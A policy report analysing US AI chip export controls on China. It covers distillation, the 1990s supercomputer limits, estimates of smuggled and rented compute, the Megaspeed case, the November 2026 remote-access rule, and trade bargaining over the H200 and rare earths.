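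Pilz and colleagues list several conditions that affect the leader's advantage. It shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Software that recognizes handwritten digits, for example, has been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute adds almost nothing. Many ordinary uses of AI, such as sorting customer emails, may be near a similar ceiling. But in direct competition, such as finding software flaws before an opponent fixes them, even a small lead can matter a lot.

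The leader's advantage grows if it keeps its discoveries secret or increases its spending faster than others. The large US laboratories have done both. DeepSeek has published much of its software, so American companies can use its advances, while DeepSeek has to rediscover many of theirs. Publishing a model's weights reduces the leader's advantage, because anyone with enough chips to run the model gets its capability without paying to train it.

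### Distillation

A developer can also use distillation, which means training its model on the answers of someone else's stronger model. The developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, many questions and collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. It then removes the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce the good ones.

The student model needs much less compute because the teacher model has already found solutions that work. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds of attempts at a hard problem before one succeeds. The student can learn directly from the successful attempt.

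In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on a model with 32 billion parameters. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 percent of the problems in a US mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples produced mostly with its much larger R1 model, it solved 72.6 percent. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, as developers commonly do to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

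Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A student model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and learns from 10 billion tokens therefore needs 3 × 10^21 operations, which one H100 could perform in about three months. Pre-training the student beforehand takes far more compute, but the distillation itself would fall below any plausible threshold. The partition keeps the chips that trained the teacher out of China, but some of what those chips produced still reaches China as text.

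In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). Their joint advisory alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It describes developers who shared premium subscriptions and bought access through gray-market proxies known as "transfer stations". When a US company blocked one route, automated systems switched to another.

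The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate research technique but complain that these companies broke the US companies' terms of use and took restricted capabilities. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice in talks with the United States in July.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The advisory calls it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

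The number of tokens doesn't measure how much a student model gains from US outputs, because a small set of excellent examples may help more than a large set of ordinary ones. A fair test would train the same student with and without those outputs, but nobody outside the companies can run it. The smaller claim, that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, is much easier to believe. Patel and Han's finding that better data has contributed more than better model recipes gives this claim some support.

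Distillation is less useful for taking the lead. DeepSeek says in its paper that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Developers also can't distill a model they can't access. According to 机器之心, an internal Anthropic model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. US companies could widen that gap by holding back their best models for longer, but they would lose sales.

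### The computer controls of the 1990s

The United States has dealt with drifting thresholds before. In the 1990s it scored computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, this was a theoretical maximum adjusted for the length of the numbers processed. In 1994 the Clinton administration raised the official definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS.

It then sorted countries into four groups. Close allies could buy freely, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Israel were in the third group, where civilian buyers needed a license above a limit that the government raised five times between July 1999 and January 2002:

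| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third group |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit for military buyers started at 2,000 MTOPS. In 1997, after American computers turned up at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, Congress required companies to notify the government before selling any machine above that level to the third group of countries. Ordinary computers soon passed it. When Apple launched its Power Mac G4 desktop in 1999, some versions were fast enough to fall under the rules, and Apple advertised this.

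Clusters weakened the limit further. In 1994 NASA researchers connected 16 ordinary processors into a system called Beowulf, and other laboratories copied the idea. Buyers could now link many computers below the limit into one system above it. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) called the control system ineffective, partly for this reason. BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure in 2006.

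### When a threshold can still work

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart proposed a test for such limits in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the US government. They compared two levels of performance. One is the most powerful computer that buyers can get whatever the rules say. The other is the least powerful computer that can handle an important military task. A threshold makes sense only if it lies between them:

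what buyers can get anyway < threshold ≤ what the task requires

If the first level rises above the second, no threshold can work. Small, cheap computers that dealers sell in large numbers are very hard to control, as are machines that customers can upgrade without the maker's help. Goodman and colleagues thought computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control in 1995. The General Accounting Office later objected that they had too little evidence for this and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines.

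Denying China single AI chips that score just above the main US limit of 4,800 TPP doesn't keep that level of performance out of the country. Huawei's Ascend 910C scores about 12,000 TPP, two and a half times the limit, and Huawei made hundreds of thousands of them in 2026. The 21,000 TPP ceiling that BIS set for case-by-case review in January 2026 is closer to a defensible line.

But a weapons laboratory in the 1990s might have needed only one or two powerful computers, while an AI developer needs tens of thousands of chips. The test therefore has to cover quantity as well as performance. China can make chips above the US limit, but not enough of them, so an imported chip that is no better than a domestic one still adds to its supply.

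By that standard, it is already hard to deny China a single run of 10^26 operations. The run needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, or less than 4 percent of the compute Huawei produced in 2026. China would need more chips if its clusters were unreliable, but it could probably still find enough domestic ones.

Total compute is much easier to restrict. Nvidia's 2026 output provided about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei's, and leading US companies use their share to run experiments and serve customers at a scale that Chinese companies can't match. Huawei's CloudMatrix outperforms an Nvidia rack by linking 384 weaker chips, much as Beowulf clusters linked ordinary processors, but this doesn't remove the limit on total compute because Huawei still has to manufacture every one of those scarce chips.

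The newest AI systems are also easier to control than the computers of the 1990s. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips weighs more than a ton, needs liquid cooling and costs millions of dollars. Older chips in ordinary servers are easier to resell and hide. Gaming cards, which shops sell in large numbers, are most like the desktop computers that exceeded the MTOPS limits.

Whether a threshold is worth enforcing also depends on its purpose. Falling compute requirements will defeat almost any limit meant to keep a fixed capability out of China permanently, but a limit can still be useful if Washington wants a delay. Suppose a capability requires 20 times as much compute as Chinese developers can gather today. At g = 6, they would reach it in about 20 months, or in about 14 months if their compute also doubled every year.

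## Smuggling and remote rental of restricted chips

Chinese developers can supplement their scarce domestic supply with American chips they aren't allowed to buy. Smugglers bring some of these chips into China in violation of US law. Chinese companies also rent chips located in other countries, a practice the US government largely treated as lawful until November 2026.

The United States keeps more control over chips that are rented remotely than over chips that are smuggled. It can't take back a smuggled chip, but a rented chip stays in a data center, and the United States can still put pressure on the operator because the operator probably wants more American hardware.

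### How the two routes work

Smuggling usually starts with an ordinary sale to a company outside China that hides where the servers will end up. Middlemen then move them into China, where dealers can sell them fairly openly because Chinese law doesn't forbid it.

In the largest US case, prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that the indictment traces $510 million of servers to China, all from April and May 2025, but alleges that most of the front company's purchases went there. Other cases are much smaller. For example, a plea deal in the case against a company called Hao Global covers about 1,800 H100s.

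A Chinese company can rent restricted chips without deception by signing a contract with a cloud provider and using them over the internet. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several such deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers there often sign contracts for five to seven years. ByteDance was also planning to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Washington allowed the sales, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*.

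BIS could have restricted these rentals earlier by attaching conditions to chip export licenses. Tan suggests it held back partly because rentals earned money for American companies, may have let US intelligence agencies observe Chinese AI work, and gave Washington the option of threatening to restrict them later.

### Estimates of smuggling

Nvidia no longer denies that smuggling happens. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (ChinaTechNews, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). People still disagree about how many of these computers are smuggled.

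The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. They concluded that smuggled chips supplied 1 to 30 percent of the compute China acquired that year for running models.

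Epoch AI estimated the total through 2025 in two ways. One starts with public allegations:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

The allegations in Epoch AI's list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming half of that reached China, the true total would be 176,000 if 80 percent of all smuggling has been discovered, 564,000 if 25 percent has, and 1.4 million if 10 percent has. Nobody knows the actual percentage, so Epoch AI based its guess partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its full simulation gave a median of 530,000.

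The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but both rest on thin evidence. The Supermicro case and the allegations against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. The dealer method and an estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk both take their main assumptions from CNAS, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

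SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which implies one kilowatt per chip.

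A complete system uses more power than that. An H100 server uses about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.2 million H100s. A GB200 rack uses 2 kilowatts per chip, so the same power would run about 750,000 chips, which would equal about 1.7 million H100s because each is faster. Those totals are close to the top of Epoch AI's range, though they also include most of 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate doesn't. If SemiAnalysis counted only the chips' own power, its total would be higher.

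SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers, but Nanos and colleagues published supporting trade statistics in December. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports shipping to China. Much of this gap arises because the two record the same goods differently. If a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records a shipment to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan.

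That mismatch alone doesn't show smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that China may buy freely. The prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If every server cost $400,000 and held eight B200s, that would be 220,000 chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s.

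Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but customs data can't show what was inside each server or whether it had a license.

### Estimates of rental

Rental is legal and governed by written contracts, but its scale is even less certain than that of smuggling because cloud companies don't publish how much Chinese customers use. King (2026) therefore calculated an upper and a lower limit on the amount rented in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

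King calculated the upper limit by starting with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left 16 million, and then the compute that US frontier laboratories use, which left 11 million. Further deductions brought the total available for rent to about 9 million. The lower limit, 670,000, comes from reported deals with Chinese customers, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

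| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | Restricted chips in China by November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |
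| King | Rented by Chinese companies | Near 670,000 H100-equivalents | 670,000 to 9 million |
| ChinaTalk | Rented by Chinese companies | About 1 million H100-equivalents | Not stated |

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled and 670,000 rented brings the total to roughly 2.5 million, slightly more than half of it from leakage. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts the share at almost half. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Two of its analysts separately reached nearly the same number, one by estimating supply and the other by estimating demand.

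### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies and became a suspect in the smuggling of other chips. It began as 7Road International in 2015 and took its present name in 2023. Its assets then grew from $33 million to $3 billion in a year, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million, according to business filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers, and its customers included Alibaba.

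The main evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips is a gap in its inventory. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 could have gone to China, but the gap doesn't show where they went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

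The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that US agents and Singapore police inspected one of the company's sites in June 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

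Singapore's police investigated whether Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had made false declarations about server purchases. They found too little evidence of an offense but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Investigations of the company and six other people continue. Some US authorities suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

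Megaspeed denies smuggling. In December 2025, it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations, as reported in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia said investigators had "debunked" the smuggling claims. In November 2026, however, Megaspeed announced that it was looking into its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

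On November 23, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). They now need a license for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will deny applications by default. BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" of diversion, but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

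The listing came 17 months after Nvidia cut Megaspeed off, and the delay caused a dispute inside the administration. Whatever investigators conclude about the missing chips, the case shows that a large buyer can operate under suspicion for a long time before BIS acts.

### What black-market prices reveal

The price of a smuggled chip shows how hard the controls make it to get another one. Epoch AI finds that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One dealer sold servers worth about $50 million for $103 million, while another sold $180 million worth for $230 million, a markup of only 28 percent.

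A buyer with a fixed hardware budget gets a third fewer chips at 1.5 times the usual price, and half as many at double the price. Electricity, buildings and staff cost the same as before, so the total cost of computing rises by a smaller percentage than the price of the chips. But smuggled chips also carry risks that the price doesn't include, such as losing a shipment or having no warranty.

Smuggling can be widespread even when restricted chips sell at a high premium in China. The premium shows that Chinese buyers still want more chips than they can get at the normal price, even after smuggling and renting. If it fell toward zero, the controls would be adding little to Chinese buyers' costs, whether the extra supply came from smugglers, foreign clouds, US licenses or Huawei. The premium could also fall because Beijing had persuaded companies to stop buying American chips, so analysts would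 need to check whether those companies were using less compute.

The high prices of smuggled HBM and Huawei's own chips in 2026 suggest that advanced compute is still scarce in China. Rental prices for older chips have sometimes suggested a surplus, but they are weaker evidence. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper* cites a Financial Times report that small Chinese providers rented out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with $10 in the United States. The A100 was released in 2020, and a surplus of A100s is little help to a company that needs Blackwells to train a frontier model.

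### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts remote access by regulating chip sales to data centers. A seller needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be about seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s about 45 times. The limit is far below the 32,500 H100s in the earlier example of a run of 10^26 operations, but closer to the 900 that the same model might require two years later if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year.

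Linked data centers count together toward the limit. Two sites with 400 H100s each for Chinese customers would exceed it if they shared work and data as one system, although neither would alone. Morrison Foerster explains that the control applies worldwide and covers later changes in use. An operator that bought chips for local customers therefore can't simply switch them to Chinese customers. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US parts doesn't apply. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see.

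The rule has a separate license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, but it exempts buyers with US headquarters. That exemption doesn't cover the remote-access control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can't use the exemption to serve large Chinese customers.

Data centers that already provided more than the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to operators that plan to keep buying Nvidia chips, and less to those that have all the chips they need or are willing to buy Chinese ones next time.

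In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable, and warns companies to consider the risk of enforcement. Operators can reasonably argue that they relied on the government's position. BIS had advised since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to its rules, and Tan described these rentals as "perfectly legal" as late as May 2026. Punishing past deals might scare other operators into complying, but it would also give buyers another reason to doubt American promises.

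The rule leaves a large gap because Nvidia isn't exporting chips when it sells them to a data center inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still use them there. Tan expects that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to consider this option. They have probably preferred data centers in other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence much more easily in the United States.

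### Can the United States enforce it?

BIS has little money and few people for enforcement. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2024 to oversee every kind of export it controls, less than a tenth of the value of the hardware in the Supermicro case. At the time, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office that BIS was already short of resources for checking physical exports.

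It is harder to check who rents chips than where they are. An inspector can count the servers in a building, but has to examine contracts, ownership records and computer logs to learn who uses them. Customers can hide behind shell companies or split their work among several providers. Much of the checking will therefore fall to cloud companies, which lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away. ChinaTalk argues that without a requirement to identify customers, the government can't know how China uses American compute.

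Location checks could help counter smuggling. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows roughly how far away the chip could be. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen.

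James Sanders, a CNAS researcher quoted in The Cipher Brief, thinks location checks could reduce smuggling to negligible levels, and notes that Nvidia has reportedly built the necessary software. This may be too optimistic, because the checks work only on chips that support them and stay connected, and someone has to investigate when a chip stops responding. The checks also don't prevent remote rental, since a chip in Malaysia that is rented to a user abroad is still where its owner says it is.

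Two bills in Congress address these problems:

- The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. It is not law. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) lists chip tracking among the proposals before the Senate in mid-November.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself as an export, including access to data centers in the United States. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current one in January 2026, and the Senate has not yet done so.

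The second bill would close the gap in the November rule only if BIS used its new power. It would also let BIS penalize a cloud provider directly, whereas the present rule depends mainly on the provider's need for more chips. Opponents worry about giving BIS broad authority over an international service. Tan adds that the United States can use this leverage only once, and that foreign operators might respond by buying Chinese hardware.

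### Failure, or a cost imposed on China?

Critics can point to the amount of leakage as proof that the controls have failed. If about half of the compute available to Chinese developers is smuggled or rented, the controls have stopped much less than their rules suggest. Many of the leaked chips are also Blackwells, which are far better for training than Huawei's chips. Alibaba and ByteDance could train leading models on rented hardware while Huawei was still struggling to make its systems reliable.

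Defenders of the controls reply that no export control stops all evasion. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the goal should be "making evasion costly, risky, and limited in scale". Smuggling is costly because the chips sell at a premium, and the indictments have made it risky. But it is hard to call it limited in scale when it may have supplied a quarter of China's compute. Remote rental met none of Rasser's conditions before November 2026, because Chinese companies could rent the chips lawfully at commercial prices.

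A better comparison is with the compute China would have had without the controls. In 2023 Nvidia put the share of its data center revenue from China and other restricted destinations at 20 to 25 percent. If China had acquired 22.5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, it would have had about 4.5 million. The formula for the effect of the controls then gives:

| | China's compute | Reduction |
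|---|---|---|
| Without leakage | 1.2 million | 73% |
| With Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling, plus rental | 2.2 million | 52% |
| With its median estimate, plus rental | 2.5 million | 44% |
| With its high estimate, plus rental | 3.5 million | 23% |

On the median estimate, leakage has seriously eroded the controls, undoing about two-fifths of what they would otherwise have achieved. The result depends heavily on the assumed 4.5 million, and China might have bought more than its old share once the AI boom began.

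If the November rule cuts Chinese companies off from rented compute in early 2027 and they can't replace it, black-market premiums should rise, and Chinese laboratories should release models later or limit how much customers can use them. That would be evidence that leakage was a loophole Washington could close if it accepted the drawbacks. If premiums stay flat while Chinese laboratories keep expanding, the laboratories have probably found other American chips or enough domestic ones. Counting the chips in US data centers that serve Chinese customers would help show which.

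## How trade bargaining and domestic politics change the controls

Smugglers and cloud customers find ways around US rules, and the US government has also loosened the rules several times since 2025, usually under pressure from American sellers or China. It later tightened some of the rules again.

### Why a government loosens its own controls

An export control costs a few companies money right away, and they know how much. Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024 from the H20, a chip it had slowed to meet earlier US limits, according to the Brookings commentary *Ball game's over* (2026). The security benefit, such as a Chinese weapons program falling behind for lack of compute, is spread over the whole country, may take years to appear, and doesn't show up in any American company's accounts. Sellers therefore have more reason to lobby against a control than most people have to defend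 it.

Controls are useful in trade talks because the president can offer to lift one without spending money or asking Congress. China will give little for the removal of a control it can ignore, so the most valuable controls to offer tend to be those that matter most for security. China can also press the United States to lift a control by withholding something American factories need.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

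In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped its sale there. Nvidia warned that it might have to write off $5.5 billion. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied President Trump, the department agreed to grant licenses for the chip, which Trump called "obsolete". In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

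Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was meant to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology and was part of a trade deal that also covered Chinese magnets.

The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found Lutnick's remarks insulting. They summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied, and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Brookings writes that Nvidia sold no H20s after the reversal, but Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, less than half a percent of the chip's 2024 revenue.

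### The terms for the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip. BIS turned this into a rule in January. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that can now get case-by-case review.

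The rule's limits fit those two products closely. AMD advertises 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the MI325X, which gives a TPP of 1,307 × 16 = 20,912, just below the ceiling of 21,000. Its memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second is also a little below the ceiling of 6,500. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit chips that American companies already sold, rather than at a level of performance it had found to be safe.

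An applicant has to show that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers. Shipments of a chip to China are limited to 50 percent of the volume shipped to the United States, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined total. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant has to disclose who will use the chips remotely.

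An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test the chips before they go to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran 2026), explains that bringing the chips into the country lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan become imports when they enter the country for testing. The tariff gives the government a financial reason to approve licenses. If an H200 sold for $25,000, a shipment of 100,000 would bring in $625 million, more than three times what Congress gave BIS for fiscal 2024.

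Tang and Tran doubt that US officials can enforce the conditions once the chips are in China. A buyer can move the chips to another site or act for a hidden customer, and China's civilian and military research overlap.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for CUDA. Huawei would then lose customers, revenue and the outside engineers who help improve CANN. Washington would keep its leverage, because it could still cut off the supply. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in the January press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

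Opponents reply that the sales would give China computing power, the thing it lacks most. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the rule would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), that is roughly a million H100-equivalents, more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The dependence theory also works poorly while Chinese chips are scarce. Huawei can't meet existing demand, so an H200 sold to China this year would mostly add to the country's compute and take few sales from Huawei. The theory is more plausible over several years. Competition from the H200 would put pressure on Huawei's prices, leaving it less money to invest, and Chinese engineers would have less reason to spend months tuning their code for Ascend. But this requires Beijing to let the chips in and keep letting them in.

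### Beijing's refusal

The United States cleared 10 Chinese companies to buy H200s, but by mid-May 2026 they had not bought any, according to Brookings. Trump said this was "because they chose not to", but the choice seems to have been more the Chinese government's than the companies'. Tang and Tran describe reports from early 2026 that Chinese officials approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a "70:30" ratio, and told companies to avoid foreign chips unless they strictly needed them. Tang and Tran concluded that H200s might be a stopgap for China while its own production grew.

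Brookings compares the policy to China's handling of payment cards. In the early 2000s Beijing kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments, although their networks were better than the local one, China UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard didn't process its first domestic payment there until 2024. By then UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals. Merchants had to accept worse service while it caught up, as Chinese AI companies now have to accept weaker chips.

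According to Brookings, Beijing learned from the H20 ban that Washington might take away the H200 too if Chinese companies built competitive models on it. This is an inference from Beijing's behavior, and China's push for self-reliance in chips began long before the H20. The reversals probably strengthened a policy that Beijing already wanted.

The commentary is less convincing when it argues that China doesn't need American chips. It calls reported evasion marginal, but the estimates in the previous section suggest that smuggled and rented American chips supplied about half of Chinese developers' compute at the end of 2025. Beijing may have found it easy to refuse H200s partly because Alibaba and ByteDance could rent Blackwells, which are better, in Southeast Asia.

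The November 2026 rule on remote access will test this. Tang and Tran expected tighter limits on cloud computing to lead Chinese companies to buy more hardware. If those companies lose their rented chips and Beijing still keeps H200s out, it will be giving up a lot of computing power for the sake of self-reliance. If Beijing lets the H200s in, the January rule could finally have the effect that both its supporters and its critics expected.

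### Rare earths and the trade truce

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets for cars, missiles and industrial machines. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, but a factory that can't get a magnet worth a few dollars may be unable to finish a car. Under the formula given earlier, a country that lost a supplier of 90 percent of its imports of an input would pay 10 times as much for those imports if σ is 2. The effect would be worse in the first months, before other mines and refineries can expand.

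China used this power twice in 2025, and Washington gave something up both times:

- **April to July.** China answered new US tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. In May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. The two governments made a deal in London in June, and Washington lifted the software restriction in July.
- **September to November.** BIS extended its blacklist to companies that listed firms own by half or more. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, in the manner of the US foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On October 30 he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea. China suspended its new controls for a year, and the United States suspended the ownership rule.

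The truce did not cover advanced chips. Trump had said he might discuss Nvidia's Blackwell with Xi, but he reported afterward that it had not come up. Less than six weeks later, he approved sales of the H200 to China.

China has kept using export controls in smaller ways. In June 2026 it imposed them on 10 American companies after the Pentagon added Chinese firms to a blacklist, as Kok (2026) reports in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*. One of the 10 was MP Materials, which runs the main US rare-earth mine. The Pentagon had bought a stake in it in 2025 to reduce dependence on China, so Beijing targeted one of the companies most likely to weaken China's leverage.

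Trump and Xi extended the truce in September 2026, but only until January 10, 2027. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two governments formalized the extension on November 9. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders' meetings this year also produced a joint Board of Trade, which first met on November 13, and a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of trade.

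The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and settled little in public. China's account of the meeting did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. A former Chinese diplomat said that Beijing now carries out its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold if Washington gets tougher. Analysts expected the two sides to leave the next extension of the truce to a meeting in Miami in December.

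Washington tightened the controls on November 19, when the remote-access rule took effect while Trump was in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry had already called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said what it would do.

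China's leverage has led the United States to roll back some controls and has probably delayed others, but it hasn't stopped Washington from adding new ones. Like American leverage, it also weakens with use, because the other side looks for alternatives. Each mineral shortage gives the United States and its allies a reason to fund mines and refineries outside China, although these take years to build.

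### The Treasury and Commerce Departments

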